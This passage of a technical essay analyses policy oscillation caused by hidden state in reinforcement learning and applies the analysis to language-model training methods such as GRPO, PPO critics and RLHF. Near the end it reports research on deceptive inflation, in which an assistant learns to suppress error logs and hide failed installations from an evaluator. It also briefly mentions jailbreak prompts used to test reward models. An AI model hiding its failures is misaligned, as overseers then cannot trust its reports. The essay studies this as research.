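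In *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), this kind of misgeneralisation led PPO to a poor policy in a four-room grid world. PPO lost much of its performance in one room and then learned to avoid that room. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it overestimated values less and learned a strong policy in the bottom left room, where PPO's remained weak. Longer evaluation wouldn't cure hidden-state oscillation in the two-state switching problem, because even fully converged estimates favour the other action there.

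Differences between random seeds are also weak evidence of hidden-state oscillation. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) studies separate runs that learn different behaviour in the same MDP, where nothing is hidden. Its method makes choices more random wherever two critics in the same run disagree. Across 18 control tasks, this reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude and the variance of returns by about half. More random choices can also stop hidden-state oscillation, so an improvement from using them doesn't identify the cause.

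### Tests that could separate the causes

The theory suggests two changes to an experiment: reveal the hidden variable, or hold the behaviour policy fixed.

| Source of the switching | Reveal the hidden variable | Fix the behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changing the mix of hidden states | Stops | Stops |
| Noise from hidden state | Falls | Continues |
| Generalisation between inputs | Little change | Continues |
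| True near-ties between actions | Little change | Continues |

Revealing the hidden variable removes noise as well as feedback, and fixing the behaviour also removes other effects of changing data, so neither change alone is enough to identify the cause. The most informative experiment would run all four combinations of hidden or revealed variable and free or fixed behaviour. If feedback through hidden state is the cause, hiding the variable should increase switching much more when behaviour is free to change than when it is fixed. To keep the networks comparable, the hidden condition should replace the variable with an irrelevant input of the same size.

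No published experiment seems to have distinguished hidden-state oscillation from other instability in a deep network. Crook and Hayes did the first half of such an experiment with tabular learners, and all four of their algorithms found the optimal policy once every square looked different.

Speed is another clue, because churn appears after one update, while hidden-state oscillation appears only after new data arrives. Schaul and colleagues found that R2D2's policy usually differed from an earlier version by 20% to 60% after a few dozen updates, and by not much more after 100. These fast changes could hide a slower cycle. If hidden state causes that cycle, a larger replay buffer should lengthen it.

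### Revealing the hidden variable

The closest deep-learning experiment found a large effect. In *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability*, Kiram, Youkana and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. The reward rises with the number of normal cells and falls with tumour size and dose. In one condition the agent observed everything, and in the other it couldn't observe the normal cells, even though they directly affect its reward and the episode ends with a penalty if too many die.

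The experiment compared TD3 and SAC, two actor-critic methods for continuous actions, with recurrent versions of TD3 and PPO. Each method had ten seeds and 400,000 training steps. The table gives the final return and its standard deviation across seeds.

| Method | Everything observed | Normal cells hidden, noise added |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, memoryless | 368 ± 7 | −50 ± 252 |
| SAC, memoryless | 348 ± 4 | −154 ± 220 |
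| TD3, recurrent | 389 ± 5 | 380 ± 12 |
| PPO, recurrent | Not tested | 308 ± 37 |

Under partial observation, the memoryless agents' returns swung widely, and the agents often lost earlier gains. Hidden-state oscillation could explain this, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because Kiram and colleagues also added noise to the observations and to the patient's dynamics when they hid the normal cells. The recurrent agents coped with the same noise, but memory can average out noise as well as recover a hidden variable. Two more conditions, one with only the noise and one with only the cells hidden, would separate these effects. The swings in return also don't show that an agent was alternating between particular policies.

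Researchers sometimes attribute instability to hidden state on less evidence. *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment* (2025) trained a DQN on a simulator of students taking a course. The training loss mostly stabilised within 25 epochs, but rewards remained highly inconsistent. The paper gives partial observability as the likely main cause, and also cites a reward that drops steeply when a student's grade falls below the pass mark. Stable loss with unstable rewards is consistent with both explanations and with churn.

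Telling hidden-state oscillation from other instability matters in practice because untreated hidden state is common. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found clear problems with partial observability in 20 and lesser problems in another 20. Eight of those 40 acknowledged the issue but did not mitigate it.

### Revealing it only to the critic

An agent that improves when it is given a hidden variable may do so because it can now choose better actions. An asymmetric actor-critic avoids this ambiguity by giving hidden information to the critic during training, while the actor still chooses actions based on ordinary observations or memory. The set of available policies stays the same, so any improvement must come from learning.

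Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, compared error bounds for critics with and without the hidden state. Both bounds include errors from limited data, imperfect features and a mismatch between the states where updates start and those where they bootstrap. The ordinary critic has a further term for aliasing, which is essentially

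$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{km}\,\big\lVert \hat b_{km}-b_{km}\big\rVert_{\mathrm{TV}}\Big].$$

Here *b* is the belief given the full history, $\hat b$ is the probability of each hidden state given only the agent state, and *m* is the number of actual rewards in each target. The double bars denote the largest difference in the probability of any event. This term disappears for a critic that receives the hidden state.

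The two-state switching problem shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose a memoryless learner takes A 90% of the time, γ is 0.9, and the rewards are 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. After the first step, the two beliefs differ by 0.18 on average. With one-step targets, the aliasing term is about 32, although no return can exceed 10 and the typical error in the learned values is about 0.2. Ten-step targets reduce the term to about 2, which fits the earlier evidence that longer returns help.

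Removing the aliasing term can enlarge another term, the actor's error in fitting the critic, because the hidden-state critic's action ratings depend on facts the actor can't observe. In the switching problem, this critic rates A higher in one hidden state and B higher in the other, and a memoryless actor can only average the two ratings.

The theory also doesn't show whether the policy oscillates, because Lambrechts and colleagues bound the expected loss at the best iteration of training. A learner could satisfy that bound while it keeps moving between good and bad policies. They also assume linear features and a fixed rule for updating the agent state.

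Gözel's control problem is the clearest case of hidden state damaging learning through the critic. Six runs with an ordinary critic started at the best memoryless gain, 1.65, and all drifted to about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps. Giving the critic the unseen force as an input removes this displacement. However, the learner drifts steadily towards a poor policy rather than oscillating.

Results with neural networks are more mixed. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) proved in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that the critic can receive any signal that depends on the hidden state without biasing the exact policy gradient, as long as it also receives the history. They tested this on 12 partially observed tasks with 20 runs each, giving every actor the same inputs. In a cleaning task, the ordinary agent's performance dropped after 2.5 million steps, while the agent with the informed critic was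 more stable. In a pole-balancing task that shows only positions, the ordinary agent failed to converge within 2 million steps, and both agents with extra critic information did clearly better. But the ordinary agent was best in one memory task, and all methods performed similarly in another. The paper's curves measure reward, so they don't show whether the extra information reduced switching between policies.

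### Which hidden variables matter

Before hiding or revealing variables, an experimenter needs to know which ones affect the return. Ebi and colleagues propose testing this by predicting both the return and the hidden variable from the history and the current action, then checking whether the two prediction errors are statistically related. If they are, the variable carries information about the return that the history lacks.

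One experiment used a random problem with 20 states. The learner observed features 1 and 2, but the reward depended almost entirely on features 4 and 5. The table gives the average *p*-value over ten runs and the total reward during training for each choice of extra features. A low *p*-value indicates a useful signal. An ordinary critic earned a total reward of 106,000.

| Extra features for the critic | Average *p*-value | Total reward |
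|---|---|---|
| None beyond 1 and 2 | 0.44 | 107,000 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 110,000 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.035 | 123,000 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.038 | 119,000 |

The test identified the right pair but gave only weak evidence for feature 5 alone, although that feature strongly affects the reward. The differences in reward are also modest compared with the standard deviations of 16,000 to 20,000. The test works on data from a random policy, but it pools all the actions, so it can miss a variable that helps one action as much as it hurts another. In the switching problem at an even split, a version of the test that used only the current observation would find no relation between the errors, and the λ-discrepancy is also zero there.

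### Where the switching happens and what it costs

Hidden state can cause switching even at inputs that are not aliased, because bootstrapping spreads errors. In Perkins's first problem, all the switching happens at the start, which the learner can identify perfectly, and the aliased observation comes later. Testing whether switching concentrates at aliased inputs could therefore mislead. No published study of deep networks seems to have run this test.

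A small gap between the estimated values of two actions can cause switching on its own, but it can also result from aliasing, because hidden-state oscillation drives the estimates towards a tie. A critic that receives the hidden state could distinguish these cases. If the actions are nearly equal in every hidden state that produces a given input, switching there is harmless. In the switching problem, by contrast, the averaged estimates can be equal even though the right action in each hidden state is worth 2 more than the wrong one.

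An experimenter can measure how much reward a learner loses when its policy changes by saving the policies before and after the change and running each one, without further training, for many episodes. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' recall task, the learner lost all its reward when it switched, whereas the score in Pong stayed steady despite churn. But equal rewards don't rule out hidden state, because always taking A and always taking B are equally bad in the switching problem.

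## What the theory predicts for language models and other trained systems

The oscillation argument requires that the reward depend on information missing from the learner's input, that the learner's policy affect how often each hidden case occurs with that input, and that learning continue on the resulting experience. When developers train language models, the reward very often depends on missing information. But the model's behaviour seldom changes which hidden cases it meets, because developers usually choose the training tasks in advance. For most current training, the theory therefore predicts a stable compromise between the hidden cases. It predicts oscillation only where the model's behaviour affects who uses it or how people rate it.

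### What is hidden from a language model

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) treat each token as an action and the text available before it as the state. That text normally includes everything the model has already written in the conversation, so the model avoids the difficulty in the two-state switching problem, where the learner can't observe its last action. The facts hidden from the model are mostly outside the text, such as what the user wants or who will rate the answer.

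Some systems hide part of a model's past from it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of large language models, explains that the system discards the model's earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives in ordinary chat, but keeps it when the model is using tools. If the model picked a number for a guessing game in the discarded reasoning, it can't look the number up one turn later.

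In most training, the model's policy doesn't affect the mix of tasks. *GLM-5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on more than 10,000 real-world software engineering environments, and on terminal and web-search tasks. Writing different code doesn't change which task comes next. Within a task, though, the model can change files and then fail to check them, so some hidden state can still depend on its policy.

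Systems that learn from their users are more exposed to this problem. Bell and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to watch a cat video but skips it because they expect one click to fill their recommendations with cats. The recommender's policy therefore affects what a skipped video reveals about someone's taste. A recommender that keeps training on such choices can meet all three conditions, as can an assistant that keeps training on its users' ratings. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on user feedback.

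### Training with and without a critic

Developers first applied reinforcement learning to chatbots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward model to their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. Early systems mostly used PPO, which trains a critic alongside the policy.

Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 performed well with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This method samples several answers to the same prompt and gives answer *i*, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

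$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of four answers earn 1 and the other two earn 0, the advantages are +1 and −1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely.

In 2026, some large language models were trained with a learned critic and others without one. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 trained separate specialist models with GRPO, which has no learned critic. They then trained a single model to match the output probabilities of more than ten specialists on text that it generated itself. The specialists' probabilities for a given text don't change, so the target for that text stays the same as the single model's behaviour changes. Kimi K2's training also uses no learned critic and compares each answer with the average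 reward for its prompt, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026). GLM-5.2 was one of the large models that returned to using a critic. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind its agent training, which makes one attempt per task and compares the result with a critic's prediction. All three models have published weights, and the companies behind the strongest closed models disclose much less about their training.

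All of these methods adjust token probabilities, so they avoid the sudden policy jumps of ε-greedy choice. GRPO also learns from the reward of the whole answer, so it avoids the bootstrapping errors in Perkins's first problem and Gözel's control problem.

Some estimates still depend on the policy after the critic is dropped. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that GRPO implicitly computes something like a value. But GRPO subtracts the same baseline, the group's average reward, from the reward of every answer to a prompt, so an error in that average can't make a worse answer look better than another in the group. The rewards can still depend on the mix of hidden cases, whatever baseline is used.

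Where developers do use a critic, λ controls how far they rely on it. Long answers need a λ very close to 1, because the weight on the actual final reward shrinks with every token. One common rule sets

$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha H},$$

where *H* is the length of the answer and α is a constant. At α = 1.5, the value Hou and colleagues used in their experiments, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a λ of 0.9993, and the final reward has a weight of about 51% in the first token's advantage. At α = 0.1 that weight is below 0.01%.

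Wei and colleagues compared these settings with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On mathematics problems, the best PPO variant led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points when each update used 4 or 16 answers. At 1,024 answers per update, GRPO overtook the heavily bootstrapped version (α = 0.1) but only matched the lightly bootstrapped ones. Larger batches average out noise, which favours GRPO, but they can't remove a critic's bias. The results support the earlier case for longer returns, but they don't show that hidden state caused the bias, because these critics received reference solutions that the policy did not.

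### Instability during training and behaviour afterwards

Once developers stop updating a model, its policy can't oscillate. The model may still give different answers to the same question because it samples its tokens at random.

Evidence of oscillation has to come from a series of policies. A researcher could save checkpoints during training, give each one the same ambiguous prompts, and measure how often it chooses each kind of answer. Hidden-state oscillation would appear as repeated reversals that follow changes in the training data. Reversals from one update to the next could be ordinary policy churn. Runs with different random seeds that settle on different answers suggest several resting points rather than a cycle. Successive releases of a model can also serve as the series if each one learns from the previous release's users, even though each release is frozen while in use.

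Language-model training often becomes unstable, but researchers have found causes other than hidden state. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. The model had changed since it generated some of its training data, and training became stable when they ignored tokens whose probability had shifted too far. They identify the main source of instability in their own method as the dependence of the policy and critic on each other. An inaccurate critic leads to bad policy updates, and the changed policy makes the critic's predictions out of date. Updating the critic twice for each policy update worked better than updating it once. The loop between policy and critic resembles the one behind hidden-state oscillation, but it can occur even when the observations include all the relevant state.

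Training can also collapse without a critic. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without a critic for 6,000 stable updates, using data that lagged four versions behind the current policy. When they replaced any component of their method with a common alternative, training got worse or collapsed.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes self-training runs in which performance rises and then collapses. The experiments compared GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, over ten rounds of 20 steps. Within each round, the drop from the best score to the final score was about the same for both methods. This rise and fall differs from oscillation, in which a learner switches back and forth between policies.

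### An assistant that can't tell who wants a short answer

Suppose some of an assistant's users want brief answers and others want detailed ones, and the assistant can't tell from their prompts which they want. Each user gives a rating of 1 for the style they want and 0 for the other. If a share *m* of users want brief answers, those answers get an average rating of *m* and detailed answers get 1 − *m*.

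With *m* fixed at 60%, brief answers earn an average reward of 0.6 and detailed ones 0.4, however often the assistant uses each. A value-based learner that keeps exploring both styles therefore estimates the same values under every policy and settles on brief answers. Policy-gradient training reaches the same result more gradually. The result is stable, although 40% of users always get the wrong style. If the assistant could also write medium-length answers that every user rated 0.7, it would settle on those instead. Neither case produces a cycle, because the assistant's style doesn't affect *m*.

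The outcome can change if the style affects who asks.

| Who asks | Share wanting brevity if answers are always brief | Share wanting brevity if answers are always detailed | Where learning can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same mix of users | 60% | 60% | Always brief |
| Satisfied users return more often | 80% | 20% | Always brief or always detailed, depending on the start |
| Dissatisfied users ask again | 20% | 80% | An even split |

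In the last row, users who wanted detail but got a brief answer start a new conversation and try again, so most requests to a brief assistant come from them. As a result, the style the assistant uses less often earns more reward, as in the switching problem. An even split between the two styles is the only ratifiable policy, and an ε-greedy learner can't maintain it.

A policy-gradient learner can hold it, unless its steps are so large that they overshoot. Many training methods penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy, and Kimi K1.5 and K2 reset that reference to the current policy as training goes on. If *p* is the probability of a brief answer and *m* falls in a straight line from 80% to 20% as *p* rises, an idealised round of such training gives

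$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + s\,(0.6-1.2p).$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the average ratings of brief and detailed answers, and *s* is larger when the penalty is weaker. This update has the same form as the actor-critic step in the switching problem. The assistant settles on an even split between brief and detailed answers only if *s* is below about 6.7. With *s* = 10, it ends up alternating between about 93% and 7% brief answers.

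If the mix of users takes one round to respond to a change of style, the limit on *s* falls to about 3.3. If the mix is fixed at 60%, the bracketed term is always 0.2, and the share of brief answers rises steadily at any *s*.

Even when users react against the current style, a cycle occurs only if updates are large or delayed. Retraining a model to convergence on the previous release's ratings would be one such update. The assistant could avoid the problem by asking users which length they want. No published experiment seems to have tested this kind of loop in a language model.

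### Preference learning with hidden context

However, researchers have studied the stable compromise directly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the length each user wants, the identity of the person who compared two answers, and the instructions that person received.

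The usual reward model is trained to score each answer on the assumption that people choose between two answers by softmax with β = 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when hidden context affects the comparisons, the scores learned from unlimited data on uniformly chosen pairs rank answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives.

A language model trained on users' comparisons between responses can learn to give the response that wins most often, even when another has a higher average benefit to users. In one paper's example, an admissions assistant can tell students about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, but most of its users have high incomes. Suppose the information slightly annoys 80% of users, a loss of 1, while the other 20% gain 20. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 3.2, but it loses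 80% of comparisons, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

A further experiment tested reward models on a real data set of paired chatbot answers. Raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the reward models' input didn't include which criterion the raters had used. The test used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

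| Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of comparison fell between the other two on both measures, which is averaging. It can't be oscillation, because the data set stayed fixed regardless of what the reward model learned.

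For the cautious version, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, then judged the answer by a score near the bottom of that range. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so it scores badly. The predicted ranges also help detect hidden context. In another version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% when the two datasets were combined.

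A fixed population can still produce a cycle if the reward comes from comparing each new answer with what the current model writes. Suppose three equal-sized groups of users rank formats from best to worst: lists, tables, prose; tables, prose, lists; and prose, lists, tables. Two-thirds of users then prefer lists to tables, two-thirds tables to prose, and two-thirds prose to lists. If the current model writes lists, prose wins the comparison. Once the model switches to prose, tables win, and after that lists win again. The Borda theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes pairs are chosen uniformly, and then all three formats tie.

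### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues studied the reverse arrangement, in which the learner observes everything while its human evaluator does not. In their main example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads only a log. The assistant can run a command that suppresses error messages. If a program doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation.

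With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF rewards whatever the evaluator believes happened. If the evaluator thinks silence usually means the assistant skipped the program, hiding a failure looks better than reporting it, so the assistant learns to hide failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the learned policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does, and the evaluator overestimates its results more.

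The opposite problem is overjustification, where the assistant gives up real reward to avoid being underestimated. In a second example, successful installations normally leave no message, and the evaluator dislikes long logs. If the evaluator suspects that silence means the assistant did nothing, they will still rate a long log above silence, so the assistant learns to produce one. Suppose each state always produces the same observation, and RLHF favours some policy that is suboptimal under the true reward over every optimal policy. Lang and colleagues proved that the learned policy must then show at least one of these two faults.

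Lang and colleagues tested four configurations of these examples with a simulated evaluator. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four, although they attribute one of those successes to luck, since the feedback was consistent with more than one reward function. They also show that the two faults carry over to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

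Every case results in a stable but distorted policy, because the evaluator's beliefs don't change. If they did change, the theory predicts that the policy could cycle. Suppose evaluators learn from experience that a silent log usually hides a failure. Hiding failures is then no longer rewarded, so the assistant stops doing it. A silent log now usually means that the assistant skipped the program, so evaluators gradually become less suspicious and hiding failures is rewarded again. The share of silent logs that hide a failure is an occupancy distribution, and the evaluator is in the position of the learner that can't see the state. This cycle requires the evaluators' beliefs to lag behind the policy. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal evaluator who always knew the exact policy would give correct feedback.

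### Underspecified prompts

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a prompt leaves out necessary facts at first. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. They ran each instruction ten times with each of 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations.

The models' average performance was 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once, but their 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which Laban and colleagues call unreliability, more than doubled. This variation is between conversations and isn't policy oscillation, because all the models were frozen.

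Averaging over hidden cases isn't the main cause of these failures either, because models often failed even after the conversation had given them every piece of the task. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to guess the missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then rely on that solution after new facts contradict it. Restating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces together at the start.

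Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model's choices less random, reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it received the complete instruction at once. When the instruction arrived in pieces, unreliability stayed at around 30 points, even with the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user.

More recent work shows that training can fix much of this. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models for conversations in which the facts arrive gradually, using their own answers to the full instructions, and largely closed the gap. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that retrieve documents before answering. Most still became less accurate and less reliable over several turns, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.
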